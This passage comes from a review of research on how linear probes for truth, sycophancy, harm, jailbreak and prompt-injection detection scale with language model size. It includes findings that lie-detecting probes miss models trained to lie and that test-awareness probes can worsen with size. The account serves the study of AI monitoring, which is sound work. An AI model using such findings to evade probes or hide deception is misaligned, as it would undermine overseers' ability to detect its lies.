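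The evidence from pretrained models is mixed. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones made the correct final word 4.55 times less probable. Adding the difference between the average activations of true and false statements made the correct word more probable again. This is what the theory predicts, although the model might also be imitating a pattern of wrong answers without representing them as false. In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in pre-training, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how many facts the model could complete and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

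| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Both measures rose together, without the long delay seen in the toy model. The researchers suggest the delay is absent because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no sign that normalization created the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction built up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore benefit from a truth feature for the same reason as the toy model but compute it differently.

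A model can learn a relation well without representing it linearly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to represent a relation linearly if the things the relation connects often occur together in the training text. In the models tested, the relation between countries and their capitals was linear, while the relation between companies and their chief executives was not, even though the models had learned both well. If frequency is what matters, training on more text could increase linearity as much as adding parameters, and could do so for common surface features as well as abstract ones.

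### How a consistent direction forms during training

A feature can be linearly readable within each of two contexts without having the same direction in both. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how such directions become aligned during training. Its abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In the Paris example, these would be the average difference between false and true statements without "not" and the same difference for statements with "not". In the table of four statements, both differences are (1, 0), so α = 1. In the early-layer version, where one coordinate records whether the city and country fail to match, the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so α = −1. A probe trained on statements without "not" would then rank statements with "not" backwards, as Poulis and colleagues observed in Llama.

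Each difference has a consistent part, which is the same in both contexts, and a reversing part, which changes sign. If ν is the squared size of the reversing part divided by that of the consistent part, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

To solve for how α changes during training, Yang and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities. They assume that the two features are balanced and symmetric in the data, and that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. The squared size λ of each part then grows as

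dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

where x and y are the strengths of that part in the inputs and in the training targets, and γ is a constant that is larger when the penalty on output weights is weaker.

While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. If xy is larger for the consistent part, that part pulls far ahead and α approaches 1. Once λ is large, its growth slows, and λ² increases in proportion to xy and time. The reversing part then partly catches up, and the score settles at

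α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y are the values of ν in the inputs and targets. A consistent direction can therefore form early and later weaken. Smaller initial weights prolong the exponential phase, so α comes closer to 1 and stays there longer.

For example, suppose that a feature mostly reverses between contexts in the inputs (νₓ = 4) but hardly at all in the targets (ν_y = 0.01). With one hidden layer, α settles at 0.67. For a network with L hidden layers, Yang and colleagues' result is equivalent to a final ν of

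νₓ^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1))

so that α rises to 0.94 with four hidden layers and approaches 0.98 as more are added. A surface cue that is already consistent in the inputs (νₓ = ν_y = 0.01) has an α of 0.98 at any depth. Depth therefore helps the first feature catch up, but most of the benefit comes from the first few layers. If the formula applied directly to language models, going from 24 layers to 80, the range of the Qwen2.5 family, would raise α only from 0.975 to 0.979. Width does not appear in the formula at all.

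Nonlinearities complicate this, because most networks pass their activations through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the targets have no reversing part, a linear network always reaches α = 1. Under further symmetry assumptions, a ReLU network with one hidden layer reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1, and α can approach −1 when νₓ is very large. Targets in next-token prediction are also noisier than hand-made labels, as Yang and colleagues point out, so ν_y may not be small.

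In small image classifiers, the researchers confirmed that α rises with depth and is higher when the initial weights are smaller. In a language model, Gemma 4 E2B, they tested a different prediction, that nonlinearities make directions less consistent. When they removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they measured, directions became more consistent for all 18 translation pairs they compared, such as English to Spanish. Probe accuracy on new examples rose by about one percentage point on average. This supports part of the theory, but testing one language model cannot show an effect of size.

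### Features that need more than one direction

Some features do not fit on a single direction in any model. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be split into two features, but the day of the week apparently cannot, since GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in a circle. Engels and colleagues intervened on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that the models use them for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

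A linear probe can still read some properties from a circular representation of the days of the week. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it cannot separate Tuesday and Thursday, the two days that start with T, from the rest because Wednesday lies between them. A larger model might keep the circle because it is useful for arithmetic. The theories about width and depth don't predict that circles will turn into lines.

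### Does every feature gain, or mainly abstract ones?

Reduced interference should help surface cues and abstract features alike, but the gap between their probe errors can still narrow. Suppose a probe's error is 0.023 for the word "not" and 0.159 for falsity, and a wider model doubles the separation between the two classes, relative to the noise, for both features. If the noise is normally distributed, the errors fall to 0.00003 and 0.023, and the gap shrinks from 0.136 to 0.023. A narrowing gap is therefore not good evidence that scaling helps abstract features more.

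The truth account predicts a selective gain, because a model must have learned facts to represent falsity but can detect "not" from the input word alone. Greater depth should also favour features whose directions vary between contexts in the input, which probably include many abstract features. But if extra width mainly makes room for rarer features, as in Liu and colleagues' networks with little superposition, it could favour a rare spelling as easily as a rare abstract concept.

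Wu and Wei's controls for depth and knowledge suggest that neither is the only cause. But they don't show that the remaining gain comes from less interference, since larger models could also compute truth better. A more direct test would train models that differ only in width and measure the separation between classes for both falsity and "not". If interference were the only cause, the separation should grow by about the same factor for both. If it grew faster for falsity, extra width would have some effect besides reducing interference.

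## How probe error falls with model size

Wu and Wei made the most systematic measurements of how linear accessibility changes with model size. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, ranging from about 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Probe error fell with size along a simple curve, which they could use to predict a larger model's error from the errors of smaller ones. But larger models are also wider and encode more facts, and the curve does not show which of these differences matters for probe error.

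### Six tasks and two types of probe

Wu and Wei wanted to help developers who use probes to monitor models for unsafe text. They built six datasets from minimal pairs, each with a different question for the probe:

- Truth: is this factual statement false?
- Sycophancy: is the assistant agreeing with a false claim?
- Policy violation: does this content break the policy clause shown next to it?
- General harm: does this request ask for something harmful? One request asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless twin asks about stage money.
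- Jailbreak: is the request harmful, given that it comes in a simple code or inside text that pushes a model to comply, such as role-play instructions?
- Prompt injection: is the request harmful, given that it sits in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page?

They trained two types of probe on each task, using ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labels. The last-token probe reads one layer at the last position. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every position, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. For the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (7B), the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584. The results below are for the all-layer probe unless stated otherwise.

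### The size law

With a million labels, the error on the truth task in the seven Qwen2.5 models closely follows a power law:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Taking logarithms gives log E = log A − α log N, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how steeply the line falls. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. A tenfold increase cuts the error by about 40%, and halving it takes more than a twentyfold increase. Every model's measured error is within 0.012 of the line.

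Estimating α requires models that span a wide range of sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. Fits to four neighbouring models, which span a factor of about 10 to 15 in size, gave values between 0.17 and 0.25.

Under this law, error has no lower limit above zero. Two other formulas allow for such a limit, but their estimates of it are zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violation. Error shrinks by a similar proportion with each doubling of model size. AUROC curves flatten as models grow because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

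### The label law

With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between chance (0.5) and the value E(N) that the model reaches with plenty of labels. Wu and Wei describe it with

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels and B = 3,400 for truth in Qwen2.5. The last fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the probe has not yet made. It is 1 with no labels, one half when D = B/√N, and close to 0 when D is very large.

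For example, with 1,000 labels the law gives these errors:

| | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Error with plenty of labels, E(N) | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| Share of improvement still missing | 0.552 | 0.285 |
| Error with 1,000 labels | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The larger model's probe error is 0.04 lower than the smaller model's with plenty of labels and about 0.14 lower with 1,000. Most of the gap at 1,000 labels comes from the larger model's probe needing fewer labels.

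The label law is less accurate than the size law. Its predicted error of 0.18 for the 72B model at 1,000 labels is too high, since the measured error fell below 0.15 after about 790. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, half the improvement took 8,200 labels in the smallest model and 240 in the largest. The law's single constant gives about 4,900 and 400, which understates the difference. The law's square root is also uncertain. With the exponent of N left free, the best-fitting value for truth ranged from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5, although a single exponent fitted to all five families was 0.47.

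### Differences between tasks and families

The size law fits the other five tasks too, but with different constants. The errors in this table are the law's values for Qwen2.5 with a million labels:

| Task | α | Error at 0.5B | Error at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Truth | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Jailbreak | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
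| Prompt injection | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Policy violation | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

If two features both follow the size law, the ratio of their errors is

E₁ / E₂ = (A₁ / A₂) N^(α₂ − α₁)

so the first feature catches up with the second, in terms of the ratio, only if its α is larger. Truth does not catch up with general harm. Its error is 2.4 times as large in the smallest model and 6.3 times as large in the largest, although the difference between the two errors shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. Harmfulness is not a surface cue, but the same calculation would apply to one. To find out whether truth becomes more accessible relative to the word "not", for instance, one could compare their exponents.

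The rate at which error falls with size varies as much between families as between tasks. On the truth task, doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. The values for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are the least certain because those families have only two and three sizes, respectively. Families also differ in their error at a given size. The fitted line for Qwen3.5 gives an error of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters, which is what Wu and Wei measured in the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to probe error when comparing models from different families.

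The fitted error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family, for both types of probe, though the rate was less consistent. This trend does not hold for every feature. For instance, probes for whether a prompt is a test of the model get worse with size in some families.

### Predicting the error of larger models

Wu and Wei also tested the law on models left out of the fit, because a curve with two adjustable constants can fit a few points and still predict others badly. They fitted it to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the error of the next larger model. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05.

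These figures are less impressive than they seem, because neighbouring models often have similar errors. Assuming that the next model will have the same error as the last one gave a median relative error of 26%, compared with 19% for the law. Predicting over a wider range is a harder test. The law predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models from the three smallest models in the family, and was within 0.02 in 68% of cases. Assuming no change from the 3B model was that accurate in only 23%. This is good evidence that the decline is regular, at least within Qwen2.5. Predictions for smaller numbers of labels were less accurate. When the law predicted the next model's error at all ten numbers of labels, 47% of predictions were within 0.02.

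The law can also help to choose a probe. The last-token probe does better with few labels and the all-layer probe with many. Using only Qwen2.5 models up to 14B, Wu and Wei predicted that the two probes would be equally good on truth in the 32B model at 9,300 labels. The measured number was 9,100.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC on truth was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's in the smallest model, but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models. In the large models, then, a probe that reads truth from a single layer and position does almost as well as one that uses every layer. The choice of probe therefore affects the size of the trend, with α at 0.28 for the last-token probe and 0.22 for the all-layer probe.

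### Parameters, width and training

Width predicts probe error about as well as parameter count. Wu and Wei left out one model at a time and predicted its error on the six tasks from a fit to the other models. Predictions from parameter count and from width were both typically off by a factor of about 1.24, and those from the number of layers by 1.34. On the truth task alone, width did slightly better than parameter count (1.17 compared with 1.21). Wider models nearly always have more parameters, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

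Two Qwen2.5 models come closer to a controlled test, because the 14B and 32B models have the same width, 5,120. On truth, the last-token probe needed 65 labels in the 14B model and 63 in the 32B model to make half of its improvement, as expected if width were what mattered. But on the sycophancy task, the all-layer probe needed 20,000 labels to reach an error of 0.05 in the 14B model and only 2,700 in the 32B model. The larger model has 16 more layers for that probe to read, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

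In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the inactive parameters still seem to reduce probe error. One Qwen3.5 model of this kind has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. Its last-token probe had an error of 0.044 on truth, while the law gives 0.028 for an ordinary Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion. This would make sense if the inactive parameters store facts that the model uses elsewhere.

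Error also falls during pre-training, when neither width nor parameter count changes. For OLMo-3, whose developers release saved versions from different points in training, the last-token probe's error on truth with a million labels was:

| Point in pre-training | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

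After 15,000 steps, the 32B model still had a higher probe error than the finished 7B model, so size alone does not make a model represent truth in a readable way. Size may help by letting a model learn more from its training text, or learn it faster.

Fine-tuning a model to be an assistant usually makes truth easier to read as well. With 100,000 labels, the last-token probe's error in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models was between 0.60 and 0.87 times the error in the corresponding base models. Error fell with size at a similar rate (α = 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models), but the tuned models needed far fewer labels. According to the fitted laws, the tuned 7B model needs about 6 labels to reach half of its improvement, while the base model needs about 100. In OLMo-3, nearly all of the gain with a million labels was present after the first round of fine-tuning, which used example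 answers. Some of the gain may come from the format, since Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's message in a chat, which is more familiar to a tuned model. The tuned Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters showed no such gain. Its error was 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 that the law for base models gives at that size.

These results don't show whether small models lack the information or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe's linear classifier with small neural networks, which can read some nonlinear forms. Across 13 base models, this didn't improve the average AUROC, which changed by no more than 0.004. Larger models therefore seem to have more information about truth where the probe reads, and probably don't just rearrange the same information into a linear form.

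### Do larger models just know more facts?

The truth dataset contains many obscure facts because Wu and Wei chose people, places and other subjects with different levels of fame. Error must therefore fall partly because larger models have learned more of the facts.

The sycophancy task uses only facts that the smallest Qwen2.5 model seemed to know, so it partly tests whether greater knowledge explains the whole decline in error on the truth task. If so, error on the sycophancy task should hardly depend on model size, but it fell almost twice as steeply, with an α of 0.41 compared with 0.22 on the truth task.

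This is strong evidence only if the smallest model had learned those facts, and it may not have. Only 71,708 of about 576,000 pairs (12%) passed the filter, about half the share that would pass under random guessing. A model that had learned none of the facts and output "yes" for 85% of statements, regardless of content, would judge both statements correctly in about 13% of pairs. Many of the facts that passed could therefore be lucky guesses by the smallest model, while larger models may have learned them.

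The sycophancy task also requires more than judging a fact. In one of its ten formats, the user doubts that an answer is right and the assistant agrees that it isn't, so the assistant is wrong when the answer is true. Larger models may be better at combining the answer's truth with the negation. The steeper decline is therefore evidence that knowledge isn't the only cause, but weaker evidence than the two exponents alone would suggest. A better check would keep only facts that the smallest model judges correctly in several wordings.

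### What control tasks could add

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, so it is unknown whether arbitrary labels would also become easier to predict in larger models. This matters less for the truth task, because they trained the probes on some types of fact and tested them on others, such as who is married to whom. Memorizing which words go with false statements in the training data would therefore help a probe little on the test data. But the error also partly measures how well a truth probe transfers between topics, so a drop in error could come from better transfer as well as from better representation of each topic.

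Control tasks would be more informative for general harm, jailbreak and prompt injection, because the training and test pairs for these come from the same pool of requests, and Claude wrote both the harmful and the harmless versions. A probe could learn Claude's habits in writing harmless versions instead of learning harmfulness, and larger models might represent those habits more clearly too. Wu and Wei reduced this risk, but only for the words they tracked, by barring words such as "hack", "scam" and "steal" from the harmful requests and spreading other telltale words over both sides.

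### Why public datasets hide the trend

Earlier researchers were unlikely to see these curves because most public safety datasets are too easy. With 32 labels, the all-layer probe for the 7B Qwen2.5 model had a median error of 0.10 on the 14 public datasets that Wu and Wei examined, while the label law gives an error of 0.49 for the same model on their own truth task.

The likely reason is that the labels can be predicted from the words alone, as the word-only classifier's scores on these datasets suggest. For example, most of the harmful requests in a dataset might mention weapons or hacking, while few of the harmless ones do. Even a small model represents which words a text contains, and a probe can learn such a strong pattern from a few examples without needing information about whether the request is harmful.

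When the error starts at 0.10, a larger model has little room to improve. The datasets are also too small to reveal any difference that would appear only with more labels, since none of the 14 allowed training on more than about 31,600. Equal scores from two models of different sizes on such a dataset would not show that harmfulness itself is equally accessible in both, because the models may only be detecting the same words equally well.

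### Place, time and lies

Evidence that probes work better in larger models predates the safety probes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to predict where places are and when things happened. Their six datasets covered places in the world, the United States and New York City, along with historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes could predict both location and date, and Wu and Wei note that they did so better in the larger models.

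A place name can reveal a location without any knowledge of geography. A name containing "fjord", for instance, probably belongs to Norway. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) therefore compares such probes with a baseline of static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same vector in every context. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general correction. It applies to R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe's predictions account for:

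U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best R² achievable from simple properties of the input, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the full input. Suppose the floor is 0.4, the ceiling is 0.9, and R² is 0.6 in a small model and 0.7 in a large one. The probe then covers 40% of the gap between floor and ceiling in the small model and 60% in the large one. Garg applied a floor based on the input text to four well-known probing studies, on geography, Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

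The floor is less of a problem when comparing model sizes than when assessing a single model. It depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model and cannot by itself produce an improvement with size. But a larger model might make the clues in a name easier for a probe to read, in which case a higher R² would not mean that the model represents geography better.

*Did You Lie* tests four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When the models were prompted to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. The rank correlation between a detector's performance and a model's general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

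The researchers also trained 13 models to lie. On these, the two probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse than they had on prompted lies in the corresponding base models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the fourth detector, which uses a model's written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed. The better results on capable models therefore apply to prompted lies, and probes may still miss lies that a model has learned to tell in training.

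## Whether larger models have a more general representation of truth

A truth probe can improve as models grow even if no model has a general representation of truth. A large model might represent the truth of statements about cities along one direction and of statements about medicine along another, both more clearly than a small model does. To test whether a representation is more general, researchers train a probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another. Wu and Wei did this with different types of fact, but their results do not show how much of the improvement came from better transfer. A few other studies measure transfer separately, mostly in Llama models.

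### Number comparisons in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark found the first evidence that truth directions become more general with size. They wrote 1,980 statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and another 1,980 with "smaller than", and ran them through the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then used principal component analysis to plot the activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most.

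In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface cues such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones within each of the two sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both sets.

Marks and Tegmark explain such patterns by the salience of two features, one that goes with truth in both sets and one that goes with truth in one set and with falsity in the other. Here the second feature could be whether the first number is the larger one. Suppose that going from false to true moves an activation by t along the truth direction, and by a along a perpendicular direction for the order of the numbers. The whole movement is (t, a) for "larger than" and (t, −a) for "smaller than", and the cosine of the angle between the two is

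(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

This is Yang and colleagues' abstraction score again, with ν = a²/t². The cosine between the directions in which the two sets separate is −0.6 if order moves the activation twice as far as truth does, and 0.6 if truth moves it twice as far. The 13B and 70B models could therefore both represent truth and order, and differ only in which is more salient.

A similar change happens across the layers of a single model. In the 13B model's early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction that does so for the same kind of statement with "not". The two directions are perpendicular in later layers and finally align. Larger models may have a more general truth direction partly because they have more layers to compute it in.

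The plots show only the most salient directions, so the 7B model could still have a general truth direction that accounts for little of the variation. Transfer tests are better evidence, and probes also transferred better in the larger models. The probes that were over 95% accurate on Spanish words at 13B and 70B were trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Adding the "smaller than" statements improved transfer, as one would expect if they stop the probe from relying on the order of the numbers.

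These probes probably detected more than how likely the text was, because probes trained to detect likely text failed on some statements with "not". In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, but −0.89 when "not" was added to the same statements.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a direction found on one topic affects a model's answers about another. The table gives the effects of mass-mean directions on statements about Spanish words, both when added to false statements and when subtracted from true ones (0 is no change and 1 a full reversal):

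| Direction trained on | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Probable text | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The direction found from both kinds of number comparison had a much larger effect in the 70B model, which suggests that this model uses some of the same information to judge numbers and translations. The other truth directions showed no consistent gain. The direction found from probable text became less effective at making true statements seem false, but at 70B it still made false statements seem true about as well as the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this. They were also surprised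 that at 13B the direction found from "larger than" statements alone had a greater effect than the one from both comparisons, although it transferred less well as a probe.

### Transfer to statements with "not"

A few months earlier, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had reported much worse transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA-30B, an older model with 33 billion parameters, using statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The networks were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were 37 to 41% accurate. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60%.

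Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements. That feature could be how closely two things are associated. The earth is closely associated with orbiting the sun in both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", so a probe for association would get most negated statements wrong.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that when a probe fails to generalize, the cause may be the model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on ordinary statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The type of probe made little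 difference in the more capable models.

Differences in how Meta trained Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 could also explain this pattern. The count rose from zero topics to four between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is hardly larger, but going from 8B to 70B within Llama 3.1 added only one. Bao and colleagues also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so a topic could pass with a probe that was barely better than chance. They read only one layer per model, layer 12 in the two smallest models and layer 33 in the 70B models. Directions for ordinary and negated statements can align in later layers, so a small model that fails at layer 12 might succeed at a later one.

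Even a small model can have a direction that separates true from false negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new statements of the same kind but 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for ordinary and negated statements was −0.415, but the average of the two directions separated true from false negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954. *Truth is Universal* also describes a classifier that accounts for negation and is 94% accurate on simple statements.

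A direction can separate true from false statements on two topics even if the model represents truth separately for each. Suppose the model represents true and false statements about cities at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those about medicine at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) separates true from false on both topics, but a probe trained only on cities would find (1, 0), which gives every medical statement a score of 0. Success on a kind of statement absent from the training data is therefore better evidence of a general feature than success on two kinds after training on both. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence of this kind when adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved their probes on negated statements about Spanish words.

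### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) test transfer most thoroughly, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a model has many truth directions, some of which work on nearly every kind of statement and others on only one. They collected statements that are true by definition, empirically, logically, ethically or within a work of fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds transferred well to the other four.

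The same probes almost completely failed to detect two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model exam questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a certain answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to that answer. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie because the user expected a false one. A probe trained on this second dataset had an AUROC of only 0.28 on ordinary statements, presumably because it had partly learned to give false statements higher scores.

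A probe trained on all the datasets at once did well on all of them. To check for more specific directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on all the datasets and removed its direction from the activations. They then did the same for groups of similar datasets, and finally trained a probe on each dataset alone. These final probes were still accurate on their own dataset but near chance on the others, so the model has some information about truth that is specific to one kind of statement.

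Comparing the probes' weights directly can hide how similar they are. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but they give almost the same scores because the second coordinate hardly varies. Ying and colleagues correct for this with

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where u and v are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. In the example, this gives 0.998. The corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. The correction could matter for comparisons of model size too. A wider model may have more dimensions that hardly vary, which could make its truth directions look less alike than they are.

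It is unclear whether models use the most general directions. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one dataset raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The model may use the specific directions, and the general one may just be a combination of them, as in the example of cities and medicine. But the effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which has little to do with answering factual questions.

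### Comparisons within one family

Few of these studies can separate size from other differences between models. Levinstein and Herrmann tested one model, and Bao and colleagues tested two sizes from each generation of Llama. Marks and Tegmark compared three sizes from the same generation, but their table of interventions covers only two of them.

In one comparison by Ying and colleagues, probes trained on ordinary statements transferred to sycophantic lies about equally well in the 8B and 70B Llama models. The AUROC was 0.74 in both base models, and 0.59 (8B) and 0.62 (70B) in the versions tuned for chat. Fine-tuning therefore reduced this transfer far more than a roughly ninefold increase in size improved it.

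*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* has results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.2, all with at most about 3 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC of a full linear probe on a varied set of facts rose from 0.762 at 0.5B to 0.854 at 1.5B and 0.882 at 3B. A single direction scored only slightly below the full probe, by 0.057, 0.062 and 0.051 respectively. These gaps are practically the same given a sampling error of about 0.022 on each score, so truth became easier to read in the larger models without becoming more concentrated in one direction.

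The paper also fitted a separate truth direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or the continent a country is on. If the product of the three pairwise cosines among any three directions is negative, the three cannot all agree, whichever end of each one stands for truth. Unrelated directions should give a negative product about half the time. The product was negative for 27.9% of triples in the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, 19.0% at 1.5B and 26.7% at 3B, and for 13.5% in the 1B Llama model and 14.3% in the 3B one.

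The relations therefore share some structure even in the smallest models, and the disagreement between them does not fall steadily with size. Some of this disagreement is noise, because small models haven't learned many of the facts and their directions for those relations mean little. The change Marks and Tegmark saw occurred between 7 and 70 billion parameters, well above this range. Still, these results make it less likely that a general truth direction appears whenever truth becomes easier to read.

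### Truth or common belief?

A probe that transfers perfectly may still be detecting something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", a concern they take from Levinstein and Herrmann. The statements they use are simple and uncontroversial, so nearly all the true ones are also widely believed.

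The later controls do not separate truth from belief. Negation separates truth from association and from probable text, but nearly everyone believes correctly that a negated statement such as "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. Testing transfer to new topics doesn't help if people's beliefs about those topics are also correct. Bao and colleagues think truth probes probably detect the overlap between accepted belief and objective truth, since pre-training mostly teaches a model to imitate what people write.

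A probe trained on facts about the real world will usually score "Frodo carried a ring" above a false claim about the same story, even though Frodo never existed. This transfer to fiction also suggests that the probe's direction has more to do with agreement with the model's training text than with how the world is, though it could instead represent truth relative to the setting of each sentence.

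How a probe treats fiction also depends on its training labels. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes in 21 models to class fictional statements as not true, along with false statements and statements about invented things. They then retrained the probes with either the fictional statements or those about invented things labelled true. The typical retrained probe still accepted more than 98% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, and more than 92% of those about word definitions. Linear probes can therefore fit different definitions of truth with little effect on how they classify ordinary facts.

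The models' answers were much less stable than the retrained probes. When Dies and colleagues put 100 statements about invented cities before a question, the typical model stopped endorsing about half of the true statements about real cities it had previously endorsed. But the probes' training data still had true statements labelled true, while the models had only the misleading context, so this difference doesn't show that the internal representation is more stable than the answers. The main results are medians over all 21 models, so they don't show whether stability changes with model size.

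Testing the objection requires statements that most people judge incorrectly but the model judges correctly. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer incorrectly, contains some popular misconceptions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B has an AUROC of 0.656 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.795 on ordinary facts. That drop is hard to interpret because a model this small may reproduce the misconceptions. Larger models are more likely to answer correctly, so a truth direction could differ from a common-belief direction in them. A test across several sizes of one family would need to check that each model classifies the misconceptions as false, and then whether a probe trained on uncontroversial facts scores them like false statements or true ones.

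## What happens to surface features as models grow

Truth and harmfulness become easier to read as models grow, but whether they gain on surface cues depends on what happens to the cues. The cues could fade, so that a probe reads them less well in larger models. They could stay level while abstract features catch up. Or both could become easier to read. The table takes Wu and Wei's truth errors for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models (0.18 and 0.056) and compares them with an invented cue:

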